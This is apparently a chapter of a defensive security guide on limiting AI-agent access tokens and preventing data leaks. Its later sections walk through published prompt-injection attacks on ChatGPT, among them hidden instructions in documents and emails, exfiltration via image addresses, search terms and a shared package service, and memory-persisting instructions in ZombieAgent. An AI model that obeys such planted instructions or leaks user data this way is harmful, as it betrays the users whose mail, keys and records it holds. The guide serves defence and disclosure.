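The ten-day rows correspond to the Drift thefts, though the tokens stayed valid for about two days after the last known theft. Over ten days, a thief has to renew a one-hour token about 240 times or a ten-minute token about 1,440 times, and a script can do either. Salesforce tokens differ slightly because regular use can keep a session alive, so a short timeout may not stop even a thief who has only the access token.

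An end date on the grant helps if it comes before anyone detects the theft. If every customer had to reapprove Drift every 30 days, a ten-day theft starting at a random moment would have a one-in-three chance of being interrupted by the grant's end date. A seven-day grant would always end during the theft, but the customer would have to reapprove the connection 52 times a year, and an attacker still inside Drift could collect each new token.

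### How much a thief can take in an hour

The Klue attackers' peak rate was nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes. At that rate, a script could make about 4,000 queries in an hour, or roughly 670 before a ten-minute token expires. Salesforce normally returns up to 2,000 records per request, so the script could in principle retrieve 8 million records in an hour, or 1.3 million in ten minutes. The real numbers were probably much lower, since many queries match only a few records and the peak rate comes from a burst. But SecuriTricks' *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (2026) describes extraction windows of more than six hours.

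A thief who fetched the engineer's mail one message at a time at the same rate would need ten hours to take all 40,000 messages. But the thief could search for "password" or "contract" and take the most valuable few hundred within ten minutes. Shortening the access token's lifetime considerably reduces how much mail a thief can take, but may not protect the most valuable messages.

### Replacing refresh tokens at each use

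Under refresh-token rotation, the service issues a new refresh token each time the application uses the old one, and then refuses the old one. If the engineer's agent refreshes before a thief tries a copied token, the copy is already worthless. If the thief is faster, the sequence could run like this:

1. At 6:00 the agent uses its refresh token and stores the replacement.
2. At 6:05 a thief copies the replacement from the token holder's storage and uses it. The service gives the thief a newer token.
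3. The thief reads mail all day and refreshes whenever necessary.
4. At 6:00 the next morning, the agent presents the token that the thief has already used. The service recognises the reuse and cancels the thief's token as well, because it can't tell which of the two is genuine.

The thief has had access for 23 hours and 55 minutes. If the agent worked continuously and refreshed every hour, the same alarm would have gone off within an hour. Short-lived access tokens therefore indirectly help detect theft sooner, a benefit the simple calculation leaves out, but only if the agent runs often enough to keep refreshing. A company that runs its own proxy could have it refresh every hour even when no job is due.

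The alarm is also easy to misread, because the engineer would learn only that the mailbox connection had stopped working and would probably reconnect it. Before reconnecting it, somebody should check the service's log for refreshes that the agent didn't make.

Services differ in whether they cancel old tokens when they issue new ones. GitHub cancels both the old refresh token and the old access token when a GitHub App refreshes. Microsoft issues a new refresh token at each use but, according to its *Refresh tokens* page, doesn't revoke the old one, so a stolen copy keeps working. According to the security company ERNW (2026), Microsoft's Entra ID departs from current OAuth practice in several ways, including not rotating refresh tokens for public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret of their own, such as an app on a laptop.

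Rotating refresh tokens gives little protection against an attacker inside the system that holds them. Malicious code like that used at Klue can copy each new token as it arrives. It can also let the genuine application do the refreshing and take only the access tokens. Nobody then presents an old refresh token, so the service has no reuse to detect.

### Binding a token to a key

A key-bound token works only for a client that can also prove it holds a particular private key.

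Two common methods tie a token to a key that the client holds. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client signs a small statement for each request, giving the web address, the type of request and the time. The service checks the signature against the key recorded for the token. With mutual TLS, the client proves that it holds the key when it opens the encrypted connection, and the service checks that the client's certificate matches the token.

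Either method makes a token useless to someone who finds it in a log file, a backup or a stolen database, unless the key was stored with it. If Drift's customers had used key-bound tokens and Drift had kept the key in separate hardware that never releases it, copying the tokens out of Drift's AWS environment would not have been enough to use them. An attacker who could run code inside Drift's service could still have used the hardware to sign requests, but could not have made new ones once Drift removed that access.

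The customer can't add key binding on its own, because the service has to issue the bound tokens and the token holder has to manage the key. Microsoft's version, Token Protection, covers refresh tokens on people's devices. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) says it is meant to stop attackers from exchanging stolen refresh tokens for access tokens. ERNW found that an attacker could partly bypass Token Protection's default configuration by changing how the program identifies itself or by switching to a web client. Protecting the engineer's laptop also doesn't bind a token stored in the agent provider's cloud.

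### Requirements in the OAuth and MCP standards

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, published by the IETF, an internet standards body, requires refresh tokens for public clients to be key-bound or to rotate. It recommends but doesn't require key-bound access tokens, and names DPoP and mutual TLS as suitable methods. The refresh-token rule doesn't apply to server-based applications that authenticate with their own secret, because they are not public clients. Many cloud agents and connector vendors fall into this group, although they hold the most tokens.

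The current MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the server that issues tokens:

- should make access tokens short-lived, with no figure given
- must rotate refresh tokens for public clients.

Clients and servers must also store tokens securely. Tying each token to one MCP server doesn't stop a thief from using it at that server. Preventing that would take key binding, which ties the token to a key held by the client. All of MCP's requirements here apply only where a server uses MCP authorisation, which is optional.

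Short token lifetimes cover only the first of the two hops to the mailbox, from the agent to the MCP server. The mail service sets its own rules for the token used on the second hop, from the server to the mailbox. Arcade's *MCP refresh token gap* mentions 15 minutes as a possible lifetime for the first token. A server could follow that practice and still store a Google refresh token with no fixed expiry. When a vendor advertises short-lived tokens, the engineer should ask which hop they are for.

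### Rechecking tokens after a revocation

Many services check an access token's digital signature and expiry time without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid. OAuth provides a way to do that, but Microsoft doesn't offer it in Entra ID, on the grounds that an extra query for every request would add too much overhead. So when an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, an access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes, according to ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026).

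Microsoft first tried shortening the lifetime of access tokens, but according to its *Continuous access evaluation*, this made its products less reliable "without eliminating risks". It later introduced continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies services when an account is deleted or disabled, a password is changed or reset, multifactor authentication is enabled, an administrator revokes all of a user's refresh tokens, or high risk is detected. The service then refuses the user's existing tokens and sends the application back to Entra.

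Microsoft warns that services may take up to 15 minutes to refuse a token. ERNW measured this delay at four Microsoft services, running three trials for each service and event and sending a request every ten seconds. SharePoint and Teams usually refused the token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, which handles mail, often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. All four services immediately refused a token used from a network address outside the permitted range. Three trials are too few for precise averages, but the delays were clearly shorter than 90 minutes.

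Coverage is much weaker. ERNW obtained readable access tokens for 740 Microsoft resources, and only 33 of those resources (4.5%) supported the system. Azure's storage, key vault and management interface showed no sign of supporting it. Companies outside Microsoft currently have no public way to build it into their own services. Each application also decides whether to request a token with this protection, so a thief with an unbound refresh token can request one without it.

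A protected access token can also last up to 28 hours instead of 90 minutes, because Microsoft relies on events to end it early. Only 7 of the 33 resources issued such long tokens. The longer lifetime is reasonable if somebody notices a theft and triggers an event, but otherwise a thief can use the token until it expires. An administrator can prevent this by setting a sign-in frequency in Entra's access policies. ERNW found that any value returned these tokens to their usual length.

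The documented events do not include removing a single application's grant, so an administrator may have to revoke all the engineer's refresh tokens to cut an agent off within minutes. This also interrupts the engineer's other applications.

Continuous access evaluation does not stop an attacker who has compromised the token holder until someone triggers an event. Restricting the agent to its provider's network addresses would stop a thief who copies a token and uses it elsewhere, but not an attacker operating from the provider's own servers. Continuous access evaluation shortens the last part of the exposure window from as much as 90 minutes to a few minutes, but does not shorten the time to detection.

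### Temporary cloud credentials

AWS credentials for a role expire after a set time, which the requester can normally choose between 15 minutes and 12 hours, up to the role's own maximum. The limit is one hour if the requester uses one role to assume another. A temporary credential that ends up in a build log or a public repository will therefore probably have expired before anyone finds it. A long-term access key pasted into the agent's settings has no expiry time and will still work months later unless someone disables it.

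A GitHub App can similarly request an installation token that lasts an hour, and can limit that token to named repositories and reduced permissions. Each morning's run could have its own read-only token for the two build repositories.

An attacker who controls whatever requests these credentials can request more. For a GitHub App, the requester is whatever holds the private key. For AWS, it is any program that the role's trust policy allows to assume the role. If the company keeps a permanent AWS access key on a server so that the server can assume the role, that key can still be stolen. Where possible, it's better to let the server prove its identity to AWS through the platform it runs on. An intruder could then use the role while on the server, and afterwards until the last credential expires, but would have no permanent key to steal.

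### Keeping the scheduled job running

The six o'clock job needs a refresh token, but MCP doesn't guarantee one, because the server that issues tokens may not provide it. Without one, the agent can work only until its access token expires, and then a person has to sign in again.

Strict limits can break a daily job unpredictably. Google Cloud's *Antipattern* advises companies that run their own APIs to have refresh tokens expire after about 24 hours. A job that refreshes at 6:00:00 one day and 6:00:10 the next would miss a 24-hour limit by ten seconds. Rotation can also break the connection if the provider's server crashes after the service has cancelled the old token but before the server has saved the new one. Two runs that use the same refresh token at once can look like token theft.

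Google lets administrators require users to sign in again after 1 to 24 hours when an application has the broad Cloud Platform scope. Google warns that a long-running server job using a person's credentials will then fail because nobody is there to sign in, and it advises developers not to build such jobs this way. A service account avoids this problem, but if the company creates a downloadable key for it, that key doesn't expire by default.

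A password change can also stop the mailbox connection. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing the password cancels tokens that can read mail, and the application stops until the user signs in and grants a new token. This is useful protection for a personal mailbox, but it will rarely help with a separate builds@ account, whose password may go unchanged for years.

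For the build report, the company could use these limits:

- **GitHub:** a one-hour installation token for each run, with the App's private key in the company's vault.
- **AWS:** a role session of 15 or 30 minutes, depending on how long the report takes.
- **Gmail:** an ordinary refresh token, with an end date that the company sets in its own register.

Gmail access needs the end date because a daily job will never reach the six-month inactivity limit. Ninety days seems reasonable for a read-only account that receives only build notices. On that date an administrator removes the grant, and the engineer reconnects if the team still reads the report. The team should get a reminder a week earlier, since otherwise they will first notice that access has ended when the 6 a.m. report is missing.

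## Stopping data from leaving through the agent

An agent can leak data even if nobody steals a token, as in the example of the fake build notice. Short-lived tokens don't prevent this, and narrow permissions only reduce how much data the agent can leak. Even with the narrow, read-only permissions recommended above, the engineer's agent could send a password from the build logs to a stranger if the agent product also lets it open web pages.

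### Private data, untrusted text and a way to send

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs three conditions at once: the agent can read private data, it also reads untrusted text containing the attacker's instruction, and it has a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If any of the three is missing, the theft fails, although an injected instruction can still spoil the agent's answer.

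The engineer can't remove the private data, because the job requires reading code and logs. Untrusted text is also hard to keep out. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, and Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* describes a September 2025 demonstration in which the text arrived in a calendar invitation. The separate builds@ mailbox helps a lot because it accepts messages only from the build system. But a build notice may quote a commit message or the output of a failed test, and outsiders could have written either if the company accepts their code. So the condition to remove is usually the agent's ability to send data out.

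An agent can send data out through less obvious channels than email and public comments. When a program requests a web page, the site receives the whole address, including anything the program has added to it, and commonly logs it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an agent can therefore leak data just by loading a page or an image, possibly without the user noticing. Searches can leak data in the same way.

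| What the agent does | What leaves | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opens a web page | The full address | The website |
| Shows an image in its reply | The image's address | The site that hosts the image |
| Searches the web | The search terms | The search company |
| Searches another connector | The search terms | Whoever runs that connector |
| Posts a link in a chat app | The link's address, when the app builds a preview | The linked site |

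Slack and Telegram fetch a linked page to preview its title or picture, so data in the address can leave as soon as the agent posts the link, without anyone clicking on it, as PromptArmor points out. An app that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its messages, according to *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024).

### Four demonstrations on ChatGPT

In August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity showed at the Black Hat conference how one document could make ChatGPT leak keys stored in Google Drive. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the attack. A user who had connected ChatGPT to a Drive uploaded a document containing invisible instructions and asked for a summary. ChatGPT instead searched the Drive for keys and displayed an image whose address contained them. The user's app requested the image, which sent the keys to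 the researchers. OpenAI already checked image addresses before loading them, which stopped the first attempt, but the researchers then bypassed the check.

The keys came from a demonstration account, according to OODA Loop's *A Single Poisoned Document Could Leak Secret Data Via ChatGPT*, and nobody reported thefts from real users. OpenAI mitigated the problem after the researchers disclosed it, according to *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor whose text is labelled "AI generated". Accounts differ on how much the victim had to do. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with the victim was enough, which would be considerably worse than having to persuade someone to upload it.

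Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* (2025) describes a leak between connectors that, unlike the previous attack, did not depend on getting past a filter. Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that searches the web and connected sources for several minutes or more before it writes a report. At the time, OpenAI accepted a custom connector for this mode only if it offered exactly two tools, "search" and "fetch". This kept the agent from changing or deleting anything through the connector, but it did not guarantee that data would flow only inwards, though a user could easily think it did.

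The blogger built such a connector on a private server, enabled it alongside Linear, a task tracker for software teams, and asked ChatGPT for a table of open issues. ChatGPT sent material from the Linear tickets to the blogger's server as search terms. One query combined details of a live service with credentials taken from several tickets. The blogger had planted instructions to make the leak more likely, but an agent could also send ticket data for a legitimate reason, because it has to mention a ticket to search another source for information about it.

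In an accident during the same research, ChatGPT began looking for a Slack tool to carry out an instruction left in a ticket from an old experiment with a different product. Embrace The Red reports no real abuse and no fix by OpenAI. It mainly advises users to enable only sources whose data they would be willing to share with the other enabled sources.

Radware, another security company, published *ShadowLeak* on 18 September 2025, describing an attack on Deep Research with access to both Gmail and the web. The researchers emailed hidden instructions to a mailbox that also held a message from a personnel department with an employee's name and address. When the user asked for research on the day's mail, the agent read both messages and sent the name and address to the researchers' server in a web request. According to *ShadowLeak*, the request came from OpenAI's cloud, so a company's web filter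 could not inspect it. In the Zenity case, by contrast, the image request came from the user's own app.

Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests, but only for the final version of the email. ChatGPT recognised and refused the first, blunt requests, and later versions worked only some of the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* describes a long period of trial and error. Training the model to resist therefore had some effect, but did not stop researchers who could keep trying.

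The researchers reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and say OpenAI fixed it in early August. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) puts the fix in September, probably because OpenAI didn't confirm it to the researchers until 3 September. The researchers saw no evidence that attackers had used the flaw, but most of that evidence would have been in OpenAI's logs. Radware also found a later technique, ZombieAgent, which OpenAI fixed in mid-December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

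On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published the Gmail finding mentioned earlier. ChatGPT runs each account's code in a separate container, which is an isolated environment. The containers had no direct access to the internet or to one another. But they all fetched software packages through the same internal service, as TechRadar explains, and one account's container could leave notes there for another's to read. The attacker's session left an instruction in the notes, and the victim's session responded by leaving the Gmail data there. The attacker first had to get the victim to use a prompt or shared conversation that directed ChatGPT to the notes.

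medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the victim's only clue was a label beside the reply, which ChatGPT recorded after it had read the data. OpenAI took the internal service out of operation. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, noted no reports of real abuse when it wrote about the flaw. However, Check Point told medianet that a later compromise of Hugging Face had its origin in the same shared service. The lack of reported abuse therefore applies to this way of reading Gmail, and not to the service as a whole.

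### What the demonstrations show about frequency

These demonstrations don't measure how often agents leak data in ordinary use. The researchers prepared the secrets, chose what the user would ask, and could rewrite the hidden text until it worked. Radware's 100% is the success rate of one carefully refined email in this setup, not the chance that a connected mailbox will leak. Estimating that chance would require knowing how many agents meet all three conditions, how many hostile messages reach them, and how many of those messages work.

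The small number of known victims is only weak evidence that leaks are rare. A successful attack uses valid credentials, puts no malware on the laptop and can end with the agent giving a normal-looking answer, so most victims would have no reason to report anything.

In these four cases, all within 13 months, researchers got data out of ChatGPT through its image display, its connectors, its web browser and its supply of software packages. Few customers would have thought of software packages as a way to send data. ChatGPT may dominate the list partly because researchers examined it so closely. Willison reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in Claude's web-fetching tool in 2026, although the tool's safeguards against this kind of leak had impressed Willison. A company should therefore assume that its agent has an undiscovered way to send data, and limit what the agent could send through it.

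### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also leak data when everyone involved means well. South gives the example of a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can look up salaries because the CFO can, and it may quote them to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. South knew of no standard way to restrict an agent to what everyone in a channel may see. Something similar happened when Shane Mac's agent posted his bank balance to his company's Slack.

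Suppose the engineer has the agent post the morning report to a channel with 60 members, eight of whom are contractors without access to the two repositories. Every line of code the agent quotes reaches those contractors, and anyone who joins later can probably search for it. The agent could instead post only the name of the failed build and a link to the log, so the service holding the log checks each reader's permissions. Readers then have to click through and sign in, which is a minor inconvenience. If the channel needs the details, the agent should use an account with no more access than the least privileged member has.

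Connectors also disclose data in normal use. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may share relevant parts of the conversation with an app it uses, along with stored memories, the user's IP address and an approximate location. ChatGPT may also use information from the conversation to write a web search, although some connected sources restrict this. An employee who asks ChatGPT to summarise a confidential takeover offer and then asks for recent news about the target could reveal their employer's interest to a search provider. A filter for prompt injection wouldn't prevent this, because there is no attack to detect.

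### Copies that remain with the provider

Anything an agent reads can also remain in its provider's systems. Disconnecting an app stops ChatGPT from reading new data from it, but conversations that already used the app's data stay in the account, as OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* explains. These are the main terms for ChatGPT, based on that page, the data-sharing page and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

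| Copy | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- |
| A saved or archived chat, with any app data in it | Until the user deletes it or a workspace policy removes it; after a user deletes it, up to 30 more days |
| A temporary chat that the user doesn't save | Up to 30 days |
| A file saved to the Library or Space | Deleting the chat doesn't remove it; somebody has to delete the file, or a workspace policy may do so |
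| A file in a project or custom GPT | Until somebody deletes the file, the project or the GPT, then up to 30 more days |
| A memory | It can outlast both the chat and the connection; the user has to delete it separately |
| An index that an administrator set up in advance | It can continue for other users after one person disconnects; an administrator has to remove it |
| A record of app activity for administrators | Depends on the workspace's settings and on whether the company has exported it |

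OpenAI can keep deleted material beyond the 30-day limit for security or legal reasons, and the limit doesn't cover chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Archiving a chat hides it but doesn't delete it. OpenAI doesn't train its models on data from Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces by default. On personal plans, whether it does depends partly on a setting.

ChatGPT's Memory feature can carry data from one connector to another. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* states that information from connected Google apps may help personalise ChatGPT when Memory is on. ChatGPT may also share memories with apps, so a detail from an email could in principle reach an unrelated connector months later. An agent that writes the same report every morning has little use for Memory, so the engineer should turn it off.

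If the six o'clock job saves a transcript of each run, there will be 365 transcripts after a year, some with excerpts from the logs. A workspace policy that deletes them after a month or so keeps the collection small, but then the team can't look further back to see when a fault first appeared. If a transcript contains a working password, the company should replace the password first and look for copies afterwards. It can't be sure of finding every copy, but the copies matter little once the password no longer works.

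### Separating private data from the open web

The most dependable control is to keep any single agent from meeting all three conditions. For example, one agent can read the company's code and logs without web access, while another browses the web without connectors. The separation has to cover connectors too, because the leak that Embrace The Red described went from one connector to another. It may also require separate accounts, since agents under the same account can share connections.

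Separating the agents makes tasks that need both harder. If last night's build failed with an unfamiliar error, the engineer's agent can't look it up. The engineer can remove any internal names from the error message and give it to the browsing agent. The answer can go back to the first agent fairly safely, even though it contains strangers' text, because that agent has no way to send anything out and the worst likely result is a misleading report. Nothing should pass automatically from the first agent to the browsing agent, which could publish whatever it received.

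Some jobs can't be done this way. An agent that answers customers' email needs private data, reads strangers' text and has to send replies. The company then has to rely on filtering, human approval and limits on who the agent can write to.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a ready-made version of this separation. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as disabling tools deterministically, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web or download files, and Deep Research and agent mode are off. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* notes that this removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. The mode therefore suits someone discussing confidential files in a chat better than a team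 that needs an agent to fetch logs.

The name also suggests more than the setting does. In workspaces that a company manages, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app, and it has no effect on Codex's network access, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. An administrator has to choose which app actions remain available, and OpenAI ranks them by risk:

- **High risk:** any action in an untrusted app, and write actions in a trusted app if an attacker might be able to see the result.
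- **Medium risk:** read actions in a trusted app, and write actions whose results only trusted people can see.

OpenAI's list has no low-risk category. Even a trusted read-only app can supply data that an attacker then extracts by another route. OpenAI warns that Lockdown Mode can't guarantee that no data leaves. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a flaw that let data out even with the mode on, which OpenAI fixed on 18 September 2026.

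### Restricting where data can go

A company can also keep the web connection but limit it to an allowlist, a list of permitted sites. This works well for the engineer's agent, which needs only three services, but badly for general research, where every useful site not on the list causes a refusal or a warning.

OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. A trusted site may redirect the agent to an untrusted one, so a check on the first address alone can miss the real destination. Frequent false alarms also train people to click through warnings. OpenAI instead checks the exact address:

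1. A separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, records addresses that it finds on the public web.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for it in that record.
3. If the exact address is there, ChatGPT loads it.
4. If it isn't, ChatGPT looks for another site or shows the user a warning first.

The reasoning is that an address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's private data. An address with a password added to it will almost certainly be new to the crawler. But the check will also flag harmless addresses, such as a page that appeared this morning or a link made for one customer. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an outside assessment, concludes that limited leaks would remain possible and that some OpenAI developers might not know to apply the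 check in a new feature. The second concern seems more serious. The package service in Check Point's demonstration moved data without loading a public web address, so a check on web addresses alone would have missed it.

An allowlist also can't stop an agent from publishing data on a permitted site such as GitHub, so the engineer's agent still needs a token without permission to post comments there.

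### Asking a person before data leaves

An approval prompt is useful if it appears before any data leaves and shows the recipient and exactly what would be sent. The label in Check Point's demonstration met neither requirement.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a safeguard called Safe Url, which tries to detect when the agent would send a third party information it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and looks for another way to continue. OpenAI says these cases are rare, which matters because people are more likely to read an occasional prompt. The safeguard covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, which a simpler product might treat as reading and allow without asking.

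Prompts for every action would be useless with an agent like the one in South's example, which makes hundreds of requests within seconds to move an advertising budget. A company can set limits in advance for routine actions, such as a maximum amount and a list of approved recipients, and use prompts only for actions outside those limits.

The six o'clock job can't rely on prompts. If the engineer wants the report to go to a customer, the agent can save it as a draft in its provider's product, and the engineer can read and send it at nine. The customer receives it three hours later, but the agent never needs permission to send.

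### Enforcing the rules outside the model

The proxy that Millstone and colleagues tested can withhold a password from the model, so the agent can't send it out. The earlier figures covered the whole set of tasks, but the same experiments also show how the proxy performed under sustained attack and which of its parts made it effective.

For 20 of the tasks, another AI model played an attacker that could rephrase its requests for up to 15 turns. Millstone and colleagues counted the same three kinds of failure as in the main comparison. Without the proxy, the agents failed in 173 of 231 completed runs (74.9%), although they had written rules. With the proxy, they failed in 2 of 227 (0.9%).

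The researchers also added the proxy's layers one at a time, using an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What the proxy did | Runs without a failure | Requests completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited which records the agent could reach | 46.7% | 75.1% |
| Also removed sensitive fields | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Also masked other fields and guarded changes | 88.6% | 65.7% |
| Also masked secrets inside ordinary text | 100.0% | 66.2% |

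Choosing the right records still left a failure in more than half of the runs, because a permitted record can contain a forbidden detail. The engineer's separate mailbox and two repositories also work by choosing records, so a build log that the agent may read can still include a password. It is therefore worth adding the last layer, which looks for text that resembles a credential, before the logs reach the agent. This layer will miss secrets with an unusual format, and Millstone and colleagues don't present the 100% figure as a guarantee.

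A common alternative is a second AI model that reviews the agent's text before the user sees it. In the same tests, the failure rate with this reviewer was 58.6%, compared with 61.9% for the same agent with written rules alone. The reviewer required 930 extra model calls and sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewer, because it counts any protected data that reaches the first model, which a reviewer of finished text can't prevent. But reviewing only the finished text is also a real weakness for outgoing data, because the agent may already have leaked a password through a web request by then.

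None of these tests measured leaks through web browsing. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Newer models have since overtaken these and may resist more attacks on their own, which would lower the failure rate without the proxy. There would still be reason to use one, because the model Radware's researchers attacked also refused them at first.

For the build report, the engineer should turn off web search, browsing and external images, and keep other connectors off the agent's account. The engineer can test these settings without writing a prompt injection by asking the agent to open a page on the company's own web server, then to display an image from it, and checking the server's log after each attempt. If either request reaches the server, the agent can still send data out, however well the model resists instructions from strangers. As in the earlier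 permission tests, a refusal by the agent doesn't count as a pass.

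## Stopping changes that keep access open

Even if the agent can't send data out itself, it may be able to make a service do so. For example, a mail-forwarding rule keeps copying new messages to another address after the company revokes the agent's refresh token. People also create these rules for legitimate reasons, so a new one may not look suspicious.

### What an agent can leave behind

The mailbox changes to look for are new forwarding rules, connected apps and delegates (other accounts that can read and send mail from the mailbox). None of the Gmail scopes compared earlier lets an application make these changes. Creating a filter requires a separate settings scope, and only a service account with authority over the company's whole domain can add a forwarding address or delegate through Gmail's programming interface. But these limits don't apply to an agent working in a browser where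 the engineer is signed in, because it can use the settings page.

An agent connected to file storage can create a link that anyone can open, or add an outsider as a collaborator. Google Drive has no scope that permits editing a file but not sharing it, so an agent that can edit a contract can usually make it public too.

On a code host, an agent can add a webhook, a deploy key (a credential that opens one repository and doesn't belong to any person), or a workflow file (commands that GitHub runs automatically, for example after each change or every night). In AWS, it can create users and keys, change who may take a role, or set up a function (code that AWS runs on demand) and schedule it.

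The agent's provider stores things that can outlast a connection too, including memories, schedules and shared agents. The table uses ChatGPT as the example.

| Change | Permission that allows it | Survives removal of the connector? | Where to find it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gmail: forwarding address or delegate | `gmail.settings.sharing`, for domain-wide service accounts only | Yes | Mailbox settings; the Workspace user log for forwarding outside the company |
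| Gmail: filter that forwards mail | `gmail.settings.basic`, and a forwarding address that is already verified | Yes | Mailbox filters |
| Outlook: rule that forwards mail | `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` | Yes | Mailbox rules; Microsoft's audit log |
| Either mailbox: another connected app | A signed-in browser and the user's consent | Yes | The service's list of grants |
| Google Drive: public link or outside collaborator | `drive`, or `drive.file` for files the app created or opened | Yes | The file's sharing settings; the Drive log |
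| GitHub: deploy key | Administration (write) | Depends on the credential that created it | The repository's deploy keys |
| GitHub: webhook | Webhooks (write), or `repo` for an OAuth app | Yes | Webhook settings; the organisation's audit log |
| GitHub: workflow file | Contents and Workflows (write), or `repo` with `workflow` | Yes | The `.github/workflows` folder and its history |
| GitHub: personal access token | A signed-in browser | Yes | The user's settings; the organisation's list, for fine-grained tokens |
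| AWS: new user | `iam:CreateUser`, plus actions that give the user permissions and a credential | Yes | The list of users; CloudTrail |
| AWS: access key | `iam:CreateAccessKey` | Yes | The user's security credentials; CloudTrail |
| AWS: changed trust policy | `iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy` | Yes | The role's trust policy; CloudTrail |
| AWS: new or altered function | `lambda:CreateFunction` with `iam:PassRole`, or `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` | Yes | The list of functions; CloudTrail |
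| AWS: scheduled job | `scheduler:CreateSchedule` with `iam:PassRole` | Yes | The list of schedules; CloudTrail |
| ChatGPT: saved memory | Memory turned on | Yes | The user's saved memories; for workspace agents, the compliance logs |
| ChatGPT: agent schedule | Permission to build agents | Yes, but its runs can't use the removed connection | The agent's schedule; the compliance logs |
| ChatGPT: shared agent with its own connection | Permission to publish agents with agent-owned connections | Yes, until somebody deletes the agent or ends that connection | The admin console; the compliance logs |

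The event history in CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, covers the past 90 days unless the company stores the log for longer. Services revise their permissions, so a company should try the rows it depends on in a test account by making the change, removing the connector and checking whether the change still works.

GitHub's deploy keys are the only entry where the answer depends on how the agent connected. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deploy keys*, revoking an OAuth app's token or deleting a personal access token also deletes any deploy key created with that token. But regenerating a personal access token, a natural response to a suspected leak, leaves the key in place. A key created through a GitHub App remains even after the company uninstalls the app. GitHub Apps are safer in most other respects, so this is a reason to deny them the Administration permission rather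 than avoid them.

According to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*, a deploy key has no expiry date and is read-only unless its creator allows writing. A key with write access can perform the same actions as an organisation member with admin access. Organisations can prohibit deploy keys. GitHub's *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy* (2024) announced this setting, with deploy keys off by default in new organisations and left on in existing ones until an administrator changed the policy. On GitLab, another code host, a deploy key still works after its creator has left the project.

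### ZombieAgent

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that altered ChatGPT's memory so that data kept leaking in later conversations. The attack followed ShadowLeak, Radware's earlier attack for stealing Gmail data, and had to get past defences OpenAI had added.

Two of these defences concerned memory. ChatGPT couldn't use Memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, and it wouldn't open an attacker's web address stored in Memory. The researchers found that the order mattered, because ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. The attack worked like this:

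1. The attacker emails the victim a set of instructions and a list of web addresses.
2. The victim shares a file from the attacker with ChatGPT. Instructions in the file make ChatGPT save two rules. One tells it to find the attacker's email and follow it whenever the user sends a message. The other tells it to remember any sensitive information the user mentions.
3. The victim later starts a new chat about something else. ChatGPT reads its memory, opens the email through the connector, sends data to the attacker and only then answers the question.

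The addresses were in the email and not in Memory, which is presumably why the ban on opening addresses from Memory didn't help.

OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address, the method ShadowLeak used to get data out. Radware's researchers instead supplied a separate address for every letter and digit. To send the name "Doe", ChatGPT opened the addresses for d, o and e. Each address had a numbered version for each position, to keep the characters in order, so a block of ten characters needed 360 prepared addresses, plus some for spaces.

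The attack required the victim to have a connected mailbox, leave Memory on (the default) and share the file once. After that, ordinary use of ChatGPT was enough for it to work. Radware also showed that an attacker could alter a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading health advice. Blocking outgoing requests wouldn't prevent this, because it can do harm without any data leaving.

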